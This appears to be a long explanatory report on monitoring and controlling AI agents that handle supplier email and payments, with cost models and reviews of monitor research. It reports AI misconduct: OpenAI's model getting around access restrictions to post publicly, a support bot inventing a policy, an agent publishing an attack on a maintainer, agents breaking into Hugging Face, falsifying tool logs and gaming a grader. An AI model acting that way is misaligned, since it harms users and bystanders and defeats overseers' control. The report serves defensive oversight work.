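The long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026 sent a message to the wrong place during an internal test. It was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It got past restrictions on outside access and opened a public request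 there.

Two signs were visible before anything left the company. The model was preparing to post somewhere other than the one destination the user had permitted, and it had spent an hour looking for a way around the restrictions. A rule comparing the destination with the user's instruction would have been enough to raise an alarm, but it would have had to run where the model could not bypass it. Screening incoming content would probably not have helped, because the contest's instructions were ordinary guidance for participants.

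OpenAI does not explain how it noticed the request. It closed the request quickly, but that could not undo the disclosure, because other participants had already seen the method. Six later record entries cited it, including one by a Claude model that another company was testing.

### A policy that did not exist

In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor found that switching computers logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that those who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam" saying that this was expected under a new login policy. Sam was an AI model, and the policy did not exist. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy," and blamed a front-line support bot. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces the statement.

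This email would have passed checks on its recipient, attachment and data, but it stated a rule that appears nowhere in the company's policies. A model could have compared the draft with those policies and held it for human review when it found no matching rule.

The error became public when a user described it on Reddit and Hacker News. Other users reported cancelling their subscriptions before Truell replied. The company then began labelling AI-written support emails. A software fault on slow connections had caused the logouts, so the customers had been reporting a real bug. The bot told them that nothing was wrong, which made their reports less useful to the engineers who could have fixed it.

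### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions. A post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name then appeared on the agent's blog, as he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

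It is less certain whether the agent acted by itself. Its operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh found that the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity. The activity came at regular intervals day and night, which suggests a machine was at work but does not show who gave the instructions. Nobody has verified the operator's identity or account, and the only activity records are on GitHub. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

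Anyone who read the draft before publication could have seen that it attacked a named person who had just rejected the agent's work. A rule could hold any public post that names someone the agent has recently dealt with until a person reads it. By the operator's account, there was no such step, and posts were reviewed only after they were public. The operator had told the agent to blog often so that the blog would replace progress messages, and when the agent reported comments, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me".

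The attack came to light because the agent responded to the rejection with a link to the post (Willison, 2026). The agent later published an apology, but the original post stayed up, and the operator kept the agent running for six more days. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its blog directly.

### Replies and complaints

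Complaints from outsiders arrive late. The real supplier, for example, complained about the March fraud 42 days after the bank change. But complaints take little effort to collect because someone else has done the checking. A complaint is also usually more likely to point to a bad message than a random pick is. Suppose 15 of the invented company's 1,500 monthly messages are bad, and suppliers complain about six of them but also send 20 complaints about correct messages. About 23% of the complaints would then point to a bad message, compared with 1% of messages in a random sample. Reviewing all 26 complaints would cost €260 at €10 each.

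People complain when a message harms them. Cursor's users objected because they had lost a feature they were paying for, but the contestants who saw OpenAI's results benefited and had no reason to object. A supplier who receives an overgenerous promise or a competitor's price list may also keep quiet. Because complaints are a poor way to find leaks and overgenerous promises, the company needs to check for both before sending a message.

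The company should also keep the agent from answering complaints about its own messages, because the agent may explain them away, as Cursor's bot did. A simple rule can forward every reply to a person if it disputes something the agent wrote. Each message should include a contact address whose mail is read by a person. If three suppliers ask about the same unfamiliar rule in a week, someone should search the agent's sent mail for it.

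### Which supplier emails to hold

The invented company could hold all of the agent's 1,500 messages a month for approval, hold only first messages to new contacts and messages about bank details, or read a sample after they are sent.

Suppose 100 messages are first contacts and another 200 concern bank details. Five of these 300 are bad, such as one that sends payment records to an impostor, and they cost €4,000 each on average. Ten of the other 1,200 are also bad, but they cost only €200 each, typically because the agent got a payment date wrong or accepted a late fee it should have refused. Reviewing a message costs €10, and reviewers catch 60% of the bad messages they read. Once a message has gone out, the company can avoid only a quarter of the loss.

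| Option | Messages read | Review cost | Loss avoided | Net value a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold all | 1,500 | €15,000 | €13,200 | −€1,800 |
| Hold first contacts and bank details | 300 | €3,000 | €12,000 | €9,000 |
| Read a 5% sample after sending | 75 | €750 | €165 | −€585 |

Holding every message adds €12,000 in reviews to save another €1,200. That would be worthwhile only if a bad routine message cost at least €2,000, ten times the assumed figure. Holding every message would also overload the reviewer from the previous section, because 75 messages a day on top of 32 other cases is 11 more than one person can clear.

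The advantage of selective holding depends on how carefully reviewers read. If they caught only 13.6% of the bad messages, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, they would avoid €2,720 in losses at a cost of €3,000. The company should therefore apply the cheap rules first and show the reviewer the results, such as "This address is not in the supplier file." It should also use rules to choose which messages to hold, because an agent that has mistaken an impostor for a known supplier would not label the message a first contact.

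The sample is useful for finding faults that repeat, though it looks worthless in the table because it rarely includes any particular bad message. If a change of model made one message in ten wrong, a sample of 75 read with the same 60% catch rate would have a 99% chance of revealing the problem within a month, and would take four or five working days on average.

On these figures, the best choice is to hold the 300 sensitive messages and sample 5% of the rest. That adds 18 cases a day to the queue, for a total of a little over six an hour and a mean wait of about ten minutes. The real load would be lighter, because the reviewer can read a message about bank details together with the change it concerns. If a message is still held at the end of the day, the agent can send a fixed acknowledgement written by a person, without supplier data or commitments.

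## Payments and changes to bank details

The invented company usually loses no money by emailing an impostor until a payment follows. That payment goes through seven steps, from setting up the supplier to checking the bank statement, and the agent is involved in most of them.

### The payment chain

| Step | What misbehaviour looks like | What record shows it | Can the company still stop the money? |
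|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a supplier | A supplier nobody has ordered from, or a second record for an existing one | The creation log, the business register, other suppliers with the same account number | Yes |
| Changing bank details | A fraudster's account replaces the supplier's | Old and new numbers, the request, the note of a phone call | Yes, until the next payment |
| Matching the order | The agent ties the invoice to the wrong order, or creates an order to fit | Order, delivery record and invoice, with the time of each | Yes |
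| Approval | Someone splits an invoice to stay under a limit, or the approver has no authority | The approver's identity and limit, the supplier's other recent invoices | Yes |
| Release | The agent pays twice, or pays an invoice nobody approved | The payment file and the approved list | Only until the bank sends it |
| Settlement | The money reaches the wrong account | The bank's confirmation | Sometimes, if a bank freezes it |
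| Reconciliation | A payment has no invoice, or someone has edited the ledger to fit | Bank statement, ledger, the supplier's own statement | Rarely |

Matching and approval establish that the company owes the money. Neither step checks the supplier record, which determines the account that receives it. The March fraudster did not have to forge an invoice, because the real supplier had sent a correct one.

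Timestamps can reveal problems that the rest of these records don't show. An order looks normal even if the agent created it after the invoice arrived, and so does a supplier record created one day before the first payment. The company should keep the timestamps in a log that the agent can't edit.

### Getting money back after release

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a supplier, colleague or lawyer to redirect a payment. Losses rose from $2.77 billion the year before to $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. People committed these frauds, and presumably human staff rather than AI agents made nearly all of the payments.

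An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen money. In 2025 it took up 3,900 cases in which thieves had tried to take $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. These figures cover every type of fraud the team handled, and frozen money does not always get back to its owner. The team handled only a small share of the losses reported to the FBI that year, and the frozen money equaled about 3% of them.

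Banks sometimes catch a fraudulent payment because an earlier victim sent money to the same account. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the bank froze it. The next month, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions, and the sending bank recalled the money. The city could not have known that the account was already under suspicion. Some banks can at least tell a payer whether the name on an account matches the payee, and a company can ask for that check when the account number changes instead of waiting until a payment is due.

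Earlier, the invented company assumed it could recover a quarter of a bad payment that it noticed the next morning. The FBI figures suggest that estimate is low. But in the March example, the real supplier complained 33 days after the payment, and expecting to recover even a quarter by then would be optimistic.

### How frauds by people come to light

The ACFE study of occupational fraud, which also concerns people, shows that the later steps of the chain tend to expose problems slowly. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips and vendors 11%. Multiplied together, these shares imply that employee tips exposed nearly a quarter of all the frauds and vendor tips about 5%.

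A company that replaces a finance team with an agent loses some of the employees who might notice irregularities, perhaps including the clerk who wondered why a colleague always handled one particular supplier. Nobody sits next to the agent. The company can make up for part of this loss by making it easier for suppliers to report problems. For example, a program could send a fixed notice to a supplier's existing contact address on the day anyone changes its bank details. The notice must go to that address even if the request also supplied a new one. The real supplier would then have had nine days to object before the March payment.

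The typical billing fraud lasted 14 months, and the typical fraud involving altered or forged payments lasted 13. Frauds uncovered by automated monitoring had lasted a median of seven months and those uncovered by account reconciliation eight, compared with 12 for all cases. But automated monitoring uncovered few frauds, and ACFE's table of losses by detection method lists only 50 such cases. Victims that already had proactive data monitoring found frauds after nine months, compared with 16 for those without it, but they may also have been better run in other ways. The data also exclude undetected frauds.

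Even seven months would be far too slow for the invented company, whose agent would make 70,000 payments in that time. But 89% of the frauds in the study involved an attempt at concealment, whereas an agent that has made an honest mistake will usually leave the evidence in place. A daily reconciliation should therefore find many of the agent's errors much faster than it would find fraud.

### How the established controls change

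Separation of duties means that no single person can create a supplier, approve its invoice and pay it, so a thief needs accomplices. In the ACFE data, the median loss was $55,000 for frauds by one person and $324,000 for frauds by three or more, although both lasted a median of 12 months. Part of the gap probably reflects the seniority of the people involved. The company can restore this separation by splitting the permissions between agents with separate credentials, so that one maintains supplier records and another releases payments. This limits the damage from one confused or manipulated agent, but it would not have stopped the March fraud, because the first agent would have entered the new account number as requested and the second would have paid the account on file.

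The three-way match compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice. Ordinary code should make the comparison, leaving the agent to read the documents. The match loses its value if the agent can also create orders or mark goods as received, so the order should come from the buyer and the delivery record from the warehouse.

Most companies let small differences through. With a tolerance of 2%, a supplier that bills €100,000 a month could overcharge by 1.9% every time, or €22,800 a year, without causing an exception. A clerk might notice after a few months that the invoices are always slightly high, but an agent that handles each invoice in a fresh run will not, unless the company gives it a running total of the differences for each supplier.

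In a call-back, staff confirm new bank details by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. The agent should not be able to influence which number they use. A careful fraudster may first ask to change the phone number on file, then wait a week before sending the new account number. The company can guard against this by using the phone number that was on file three months earlier. At five minutes a call, checking the 200 monthly changes would take about 17 hours. An agent could make the calls, but the company should first test whether the agent notices hesitant or evasive answers.

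Spending limits need the most adjustment. A limit on each payment works for a clerk partly because a clerk is slow, but an agent could release 500 payments in a few minutes, each under the limit. It could also split a €12,000 invoice into three payments of €4,000 to stay under a €5,000 threshold, perhaps because it had learned that smaller payments go through. The company therefore needs limits on totals and on speed. Suppose it allows no more than €40,000 a day to go to payees whose bank details changed in the past month. A normal day has three such payments of about €8,000 each, which fit under the cap. If every other check failed, the company could lose no more than €40,000 a day this way. The bank or payment system should enforce the cap.

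Duplicate checks usually look for the same supplier, invoice number and amount. They can miss a duplicate if an agent reads "INV-0482" on an invoice and "482" on the reminder, then enters both as invoices. Code can strip prefixes and leading zeros before comparing invoice numbers. It can also look for invoices from the same supplier for the same amount within 30 days, whatever their numbers, excluding fixed bills such as rent.

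### Anthropic's shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from the AI safety company Andon Labs. In the first phase, customers paid through the payment app Venmo, and Anthropic reports that for a time the agent told them to pay into an account it had made up. Nobody had attacked the agent or asked it to change the bank details. A rule that checked every account in an outgoing message against the shop's own would have caught the first message with the made-up account.

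The agent also offered metal cubes without checking what they cost, and it took its largest loss by buying cubes and then selling them for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned a staff discount that nearly every customer qualified for, the agent said it would eliminate discount codes, but it offered them again within days. A checkout system that refused any price below cost would have limited the discounts even after the agent abandoned its plan.

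For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The company considers the research requirement one of its most effective changes, though it made several over the same months and did not test them separately.

The agent was still easy to mislead about who was in charge. During a vote to name a new "CEO" agent, a staff member convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for one name. The agent eventually announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual CEO, and the people running the experiment had to step in. An approval rule depends on an accurate list of approvers, so a company should keep that list where the agent cannot change it.

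The experiment involved small sums, older models and customers who enjoyed tricking the agent. The agent also had no way to pay for purchases itself, so a person always checked them first. The experiment is useful evidence on how an agent sets prices and deals with customers, but it can't show what the agent would have done with direct access to a bank account.

### Two approvers on the same model

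Many companies require two people to approve a large payment, on the theory that one will notice what the other misses. If each of two approvers misses 20% of bad changes and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. If they always miss the same ones, the second approver adds nothing. In general, for two approvers with the same miss rate *m* and a correlation *r* between their misses:

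*chance that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)*

With ten bad bank changes a month and a 20% miss rate, the invented company would lose:

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Bad changes that get through | Loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.4 | €3,200 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.2 | €9,600 |
| 1 | 20% | 2 | €16,000 |

The CEO agent in Project Vend shows why the correlation may be high when both approvers use the same model. Anthropic gave it control over the shopkeeper's financial decisions, partly to stop indiscriminate discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which lost all the revenue from the sale. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance,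 both agents were ready to go ahead, but another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic says the CEO shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both used the same underlying model.

The experiment did not measure the correlation. Some of the requests for leniency may have been reasonable, and Anthropic did not try a CEO built on another company's model. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. Other developers do this too, so a different model might have been just as generous.

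Giving the second approver different evidence may therefore matter more than using a different model. In the March example, two agents reading the same convincing email could both accept it, even if they came from different developers. Someone who phones the supplier learns something that isn't in the email. If the company uses a second agent, that agent should work from the original documents, not the first agent's summary, and the company should measure how often both miss the same seeded test. If each agent misses 20 of 100 bad cases and their errors are independent, both will miss about four of the same cases. If both miss 15 of the same cases, the second agent catches only five of the 20 that the first missed.

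### Agents in US bank accounts

In October 2026, banks began to encounter a related problem with AI agents from outside the bank. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that large US banks had detected such agents operating in customers' accounts, and that some seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Some had also contacted call centres.

Most of this comes from people Mills does not name, and the on-record statements are much narrower. A Chase spokesperson advised customers not to give anyone their usernames and passwords, and Morgan Stanley told Mills that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms." EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026) adds that Reuters had not independently confirmed the account, and that Axios did not identify which banks knew of unauthorised access. The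 reports give no figures for cases or losses.

Mills' less dramatic claim is easier to believe. In many cases, Mills told CBS News, customers had simply given their login to an agent the bank had not vetted (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, 2026). That breaks most banks' rules even when the customer consents. Mills' sources say many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. That would also make it hard to show that an agent had exceeded its instructions.

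If a company lets its payment agent log in to the bank as one of its clerks, the bank's records will attribute both the agent's and the clerk's payments to the clerk, and an investigator could not tell whose were whose. The agent should have its own identity at the bank, with no more access than it needs. Mills reports that most banks already allow or are moving towards read-only access for outside agents, which would be enough for an agent that only reconciles statements.

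### Signed purchase authorisations

Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to record who authorised an agent's purchase. At its launch in September 2025, it used three kinds of digitally signed record, called mandates. An intent mandate sets the limits within which the agent may later buy something by itself. A cart mandate records the exact items and price that the user approved. A payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part. The signature on a record proves that someone with the right key approved its text and that nobody has altered it since.

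In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives an example of what can still go wrong. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the payment service has a record of the charge, and the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. The retailer may have accepted an access token, a digital pass that the user approved weeks earlier for purchases in general.

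According to Luitel, a complete chain of evidence would need to tie the user's account to a particular agent and task, set limits for that task, link the records of every company involved, check each action before it happens, and reveal any later alteration. The agent's provider would turn the user's request into limits that other systems could enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the user would approve those limits before the agent started.

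Even then, the records would prove only what each party saw and approved. The provider might mistranslate the request, and a user in a hurry might approve the translation without noticing. At the invented company, a manager could sign an authorisation to pay the supplier on order 7719 up to €4,200. If that supplier's file already contained a fraudster's account number, the money would go to the fraudster even though the signature was valid and the amount was within the limit. To prevent this, the authorisation would have to include the account number, and someone would have to know that the number was right.

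Signed records are still useful because a payment system can refuse any payment that lacks one, and a company in a dispute can use them to establish which party exceeded its authority. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting under authority delegated by users to keep real-time records of what they do. Fortune reports that the bill would not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across companies' systems.

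### What to check at release

Release is the best place to stop a loss, but a payment can look perfectly ordinary there, as the March payment did. Instead of asking a person to look for signs of fraud in every payment, the company should have code confirm that the earlier controls took place:

- the payment is on the approved list, and nobody has paid that invoice before;
- the account number is the same as it was at approval;
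- if the account number has changed in the past month, the file contains a note of a call-back;
- the running totals are within their limits.

At three a day, about 60 payments a month go to recently changed accounts. If staff forgot to record the call for 5% of them, the third rule would hold three good payments a month, which would cost €30 to review. The rule would also have held the March payment, if someone other than the agent wrote the call-back notes.

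For an early warning, the company has to monitor a step before payments are released, and the earlier cost comparison favoured bank-detail changes for this kind of fraud. But counting the payments released each day to recently changed accounts can help the company notice the second or third bad payment in a series. If the average is three a day, chance alone would produce a day with ten or more less than once in three years. Such a day could mean that a fraudster is writing to many suppliers' customers at once, or that the agent has started accepting requests it used to question.

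Reconciliation comes too late to stop a fraudulent payment, but it can prevent further ones. The usual comparison of the bank statement with the ledger would not have exposed the March fraud, since both showed a payment to that supplier. The supplier's own statement of account would have shown the invoice as unpaid. If that statement had arrived on 31 March and someone other than the agent had compared it with the ledger, the company would have learned of the fraud two weeks before the complaint. The company could ask its largest suppliers for monthly statements and have a program match them against its payments.

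## Whole runs and groups of agents

The March fraud took two runs of the invoice agent, one that changed the supplier's bank account and one that paid into it nine days later. A check that judges one action at a time could pass every step in both runs. A monitor that reads whole runs, compares many runs or follows several agents at once can catch some cases like this, but it costs more to run and often raises the alarm later.

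### How acceptable steps add up

Some rules apply only to combinations of actions, such as the rule that no run may both create an order and pay against it. A gate that receives only the payment cannot apply that rule.

Weak evidence can also build up over a run. Suppose one run in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor detects eight oddities in a run, each twice as common in bad runs as in good ones. One oddity raises the odds that the run is bad from 1:999 to 2:999, which hardly justifies a review. If the eight are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2⁸, or 256, which raises the chance that the run is bad to about 20%. In practice, one missing file can cause several oddities, so the real chance would be lower.

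OpenAI encountered the problem with the long-running model that publicly posted its contest results. OpenAI reports that in another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a check blocked it, the model got around the block through steps that each looked acceptable. It stated its purpose both in messages to the user and in its written reasoning.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from these incidents. OpenAI had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added the monitor that reads the whole run. When this monitor pauses a session, the user reviews the session and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

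To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It did not publish the catch rate, the false alarm rate or the number of situations. The model does not always repeat a bad action on replay, so chance may explain some of the improvement.

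The misses may have been more dangerous than their rating suggests. In one, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. A company that rates misses by the damage done, instead of by what the agent attempted, will overestimate how well its monitor works.

### Reviewing runs after they end

By March 2026, OpenAI was reviewing whole runs of its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a GPT-5.4 Thinking model reads each session within 30 minutes after it ends, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. The monitor gives suspicious cases a category and severity level, and people investigate them.

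In five months the monitor checked tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. No real session reached the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. Even if the total was only 20 million runs, the monitor raised one moderate alert per 20,000 runs. These alerts averaged about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read carefully.

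The monitor flagged every case that staff had reported independently, and others that nobody had reported. This is limited evidence that the monitor misses few cases. If staff had reported 20 cases, for example, flagging all of them would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%. Staff also report only the cases they notice, which are probably easier for a monitor to catch too. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure the miss rate in ordinary use.

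The reviews helped identify the causes of misbehavior as well as the misbehavior itself. In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before settling on an acceptable approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behavior. Rewording the instructions made such cases rarer but did not eliminate them.

Reviewing a session once it ends works well when sessions are short. An invoice run takes minutes, so the invented company could read the whole run well before a payment due next week. If a run lasts four days, a wrong step on the first morning may go unread until the fifth day. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI does not explain in its July account why its earlier checks caught the long-running model only afterwards. The checks may have been late partly because they waited for sessions to end, though OpenAI does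 not say in the account whether the March monitor covered that model.

Mowshowitz also objects that the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts rather than remove its tendency to make them. A company that rents its model can do little about the tendency, but it can count the attempts. If attempts double and the monitor stops all of them, the company still loses nothing, but it depends much more on the monitor.

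### When the monitor is the same kind of model

Some readers of OpenAI's March account objected to the company using its latest model to monitor that same model, because a model that began to scheme might not report itself. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system agreed that the company needs to watch for collusion and measure it, but thought the most powerful models were still the best choice on balance. Most of the misbehaviour OpenAI sees is an excessive focus on completing the task, and several monitors, including older models, read each run.

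That is a fair answer for overeager agents, which have no obvious reason to protect one another. It is less convincing for shared blind spots, because an agent and a monitor built on the same model may miss the same problems, just as two approvers do.

METR saw something like this in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, described below. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts, some of which came from agents running on the same model. The analysing model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

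### Actions, reasoning, plans and results

The record of actions is the place to start, because an agent does harm through its actions and every agent that uses tools produces such a record. The record shows what the agent did but often not why. An agent that opens 30 supplier files may be looking for a duplicate invoice or may have lost track of its task.

A monitor can settle that question by reading the agent's written reasoning, sometimes before the agent acts. OpenAI's long-running model stated what it was doing, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that the attack was out of bounds. In METR's transcripts, one agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The agents were keen to alter the record of their actions, which they thought an automated grader would read, but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning.

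Reasoning is still an unreliable place for the only monitor. Many commercial models do not show their full reasoning, and what they show may leave out the real cause of an action. An agent that pays a fraudster by mistake will also write honest reasoning about a supplier who has changed banks. Bad reasoning can mislead a monitor too, which is why Anthropic keeps the agent's explanations from the classifier that checks its tool calls. A company with access to reasoning could use one monitor to check the actions alone and another to check everything, then review the runs where they disagree.

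Agents can falsify the action record. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained tool-call records that agents had falsified, in what appeared to be small tests. The company should therefore take the record from the systems the agent acts on, such as the bank and the supplier database, as well as from the agent's own log.

A plan is most useful later in the run, when the monitor can compare it with the agent's actions. If the plan was to pay an invoice and the agent has edited a supplier's phone number, the monitor has a specific mismatch to investigate, even though the edit may be innocent.

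Checking only the final result is easy and often enough to catch honest mistakes, but it can reward misbehaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training task in which an agent was supposed to recreate a program. The agent broke into the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success. An automatic test of the finished program could not have distinguished the copy from honest work.

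### How often to check during a run

If a monitor checks every *k* steps, and a bad step is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checks, the average delay is:

*average delay in steps = (k − 1) / 2*

Checking every 3 steps gives an average delay of 1 step, and checking every 15 gives an average delay of 7. A 7-step delay may be harmless while the agent is reading files but too long if the third of those steps sends money.

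Frequent checks take a lot of computation when the monitor rereads the run from the start each time. Checking a run of *n* steps after every step means reading *n(n + 1)/2* steps in total. That is only 55 for a ten-step invoice run, but about 500,000 for a run of 1,000 steps. Checking the longer run every 15 steps cuts the total to about 34,000. A monitor that can reuse its earlier processing would need much less computation in each case.

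*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how the interval between checks affects a coding agent's work. The monitor read the agent's recent steps at fixed intervals and gave it advice. The tests used 300 programming tasks, of which the agent had solved 145 without help and failed 155. With a check every 3 steps, the agent solved 24% of the tasks it had previously failed, compared with 14% with a check every 15 steps. Checking every 3 steps used about 50% more computing.

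The interval made little difference on the 145 tasks the agent could already do. The agent solved at least 88% of them at every setting, so it failed up to 17 tasks it had solved alone. Some of those failures would have happened anyway, because an agent's results vary between runs, but the advice may have caused others.

Wang and colleagues also tested a monitor that triggered only when the agent's actions matched a fixed pattern, such as repeating a failed step. It never triggered in 35 of the 152 tasks the agent failed. In those cases, the agent had repaired the wrong piece of code or made a bad repair, without doing anything that looked odd.

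Their own system waits longer before the next check when the last one found at most minor problems. After a serious problem, it discards the agent's proposed step and goes back to frequent checks. One coding agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks with this system than without a monitor, and another solved 47 more. The experiment measured reliability and did not look for misconduct. When monitoring for misconduct, I would be wary of checking less often after a period without problems, because an agent can work properly for hours before it meets its first obstacle.

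A schedule based on the agent's actions avoids this by requiring a check before every step that is hard to undo, however well the run has gone so far.

For the invented company, that means reading each run once, just before its payment is released. If reading all ten tool calls costs €0.10, instead of €0.02 for the payment alone, the monthly bill rises from €200 to €1,000. Preventing one extra wrong payment of €1,500 would cover the difference.

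### Predicting that a run will fail

A monitor may not need access to the agent's reasoning to detect that a run is going badly. For *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 2,183 runs in which agents built on five models carried out tasks on websites. After each step, a simple statistical model estimated the risk that the run had gone wrong.

One version of the monitor used 31 counts and rates from the log, such as repeated actions, loops and errors. Another also checked consistency by asking the agent ten times at each step what it intended to do and measuring how much the answers varied. Pan and colleagues compared both with an existing method that needs the model's internal probabilities, on 1,576 runs for which all the methods had data.

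The monitor stopped a run when the risk crossed a threshold. A catch counted only if it came after the decisive error and before the run ended by itself:

| Successful runs wrongly stopped, at most | Failed runs caught: log counts | Log counts and repeated questions | Internal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.0% | 19.9% | 20.5% |
| 10% | 28.9% | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| 15% | 37.8% | 37.5% | 37.2% |
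| 20% | 43.0% | 41.2% | 41.1% |

The simple counts did about as well as the other methods, so a company without access to a model's internals loses little here. None of the methods did well enough to stop invoice runs automatically. Suppose 100 of the invented company's 10,000 monthly runs fail. At the 5% setting, the monitor would catch 19 of them and stop 495 good ones, for a precision of about 4%. These stops would more than double the exception queue. The company could instead use the same score to choose which finished runs a reviewer reads first, where a false alarm would take up only a few minutes.

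The monitor also predicts failure, which is different from misbehaviour. A stuck agent clicks the same button again and again, while an agent that pays a fraudster may finish the job quickly and without errors.

To label past runs, Pan and colleagues had an AI model mark the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and they treated only the steps from there on as bad. When they instead labelled every step of a failed run as bad, the monitor learned to treat ordinary early steps as risky. It then stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs, compared with about 28% under the first method at the same threshold. Using one threshold for both probably exaggerates the gap, since the cruder labels raise all the risk scores. Still, a company that keeps a file of bad runs should record the step where each one went wrong.

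### Asking the agent a question

When a run looks suspicious, a monitor can question the agent instead of stopping the run. In *Interactive Monitoring*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that could ask an agent about what it had just done but could not block anything. The agents worked on ten office-style tasks involving email, banking, travel and files. In some runs, the researchers also gave the agent a harmful side task that its user had not requested.

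Agents that merely expected live oversight completed the side task in 46.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% when the monitor often questioned them about specific actions. The size of this reduction is uncertain because there were only ten tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 9 to 43 percentage points. When the monitor asked stock questions unrelated to the agent's actions, the rate was 44.4%. In a separate comparison that started from the same first question, the rate was 44.0% when the monitor then fell silent and 21.3% when it kept asking.

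In runs with no side task, the main monitor asked an average of 9.9 questions, which lowered success at the user's task by an estimated 8.8 percentage points. Asking only when something looked doubtful had little or no effect on success in these runs, but it reduced the side-task rate less, to 29.3%.

Shan and colleagues also tested a monitor that could end the run. It may have prevented a few more side tasks than questioning did, though the difference was well within the margin of error. In runs with a side task, it lowered the agents' success at their legitimate work by 13.5 points more than questioning did. In honest runs, the two methods did equally well.

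The monitor asked questions only after an action was complete, so it could not prevent the first harmful action. In Shan and colleagues' illustration, an agent emails a meeting agenda containing a secret key to an outsider. After the monitor asks about the recipient, the agent sends the next agenda only to attendees, but the key has already leaked. Shan and colleagues also assigned the side tasks, so the experiment cannot show how an agent would respond if it had gone astray on its own.

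At the invented company, questions from the monitor would suit steps that someone can still reverse. If a run creates an order after the invoice has arrived, the monitor could ask the agent who requested the goods. The agent might withdraw the order, or point to a buyer's email that a person can check. The agent's answer alone should not clear the run. In the experiment, the monitor's questions helped a later reviewer tell bad runs from good ones, but the agents' answers did not consistently help.

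### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit security flaws. The test involved tens of thousands of agents, and each was supposed to work alone. METR, which investigated with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents shared an unsanctioned message board on an internal service for software packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack.

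Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They came to believe that a grader would read their records to see how they had reached the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI was not using such a grader.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced the alarm to a test in which agents were using the package service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

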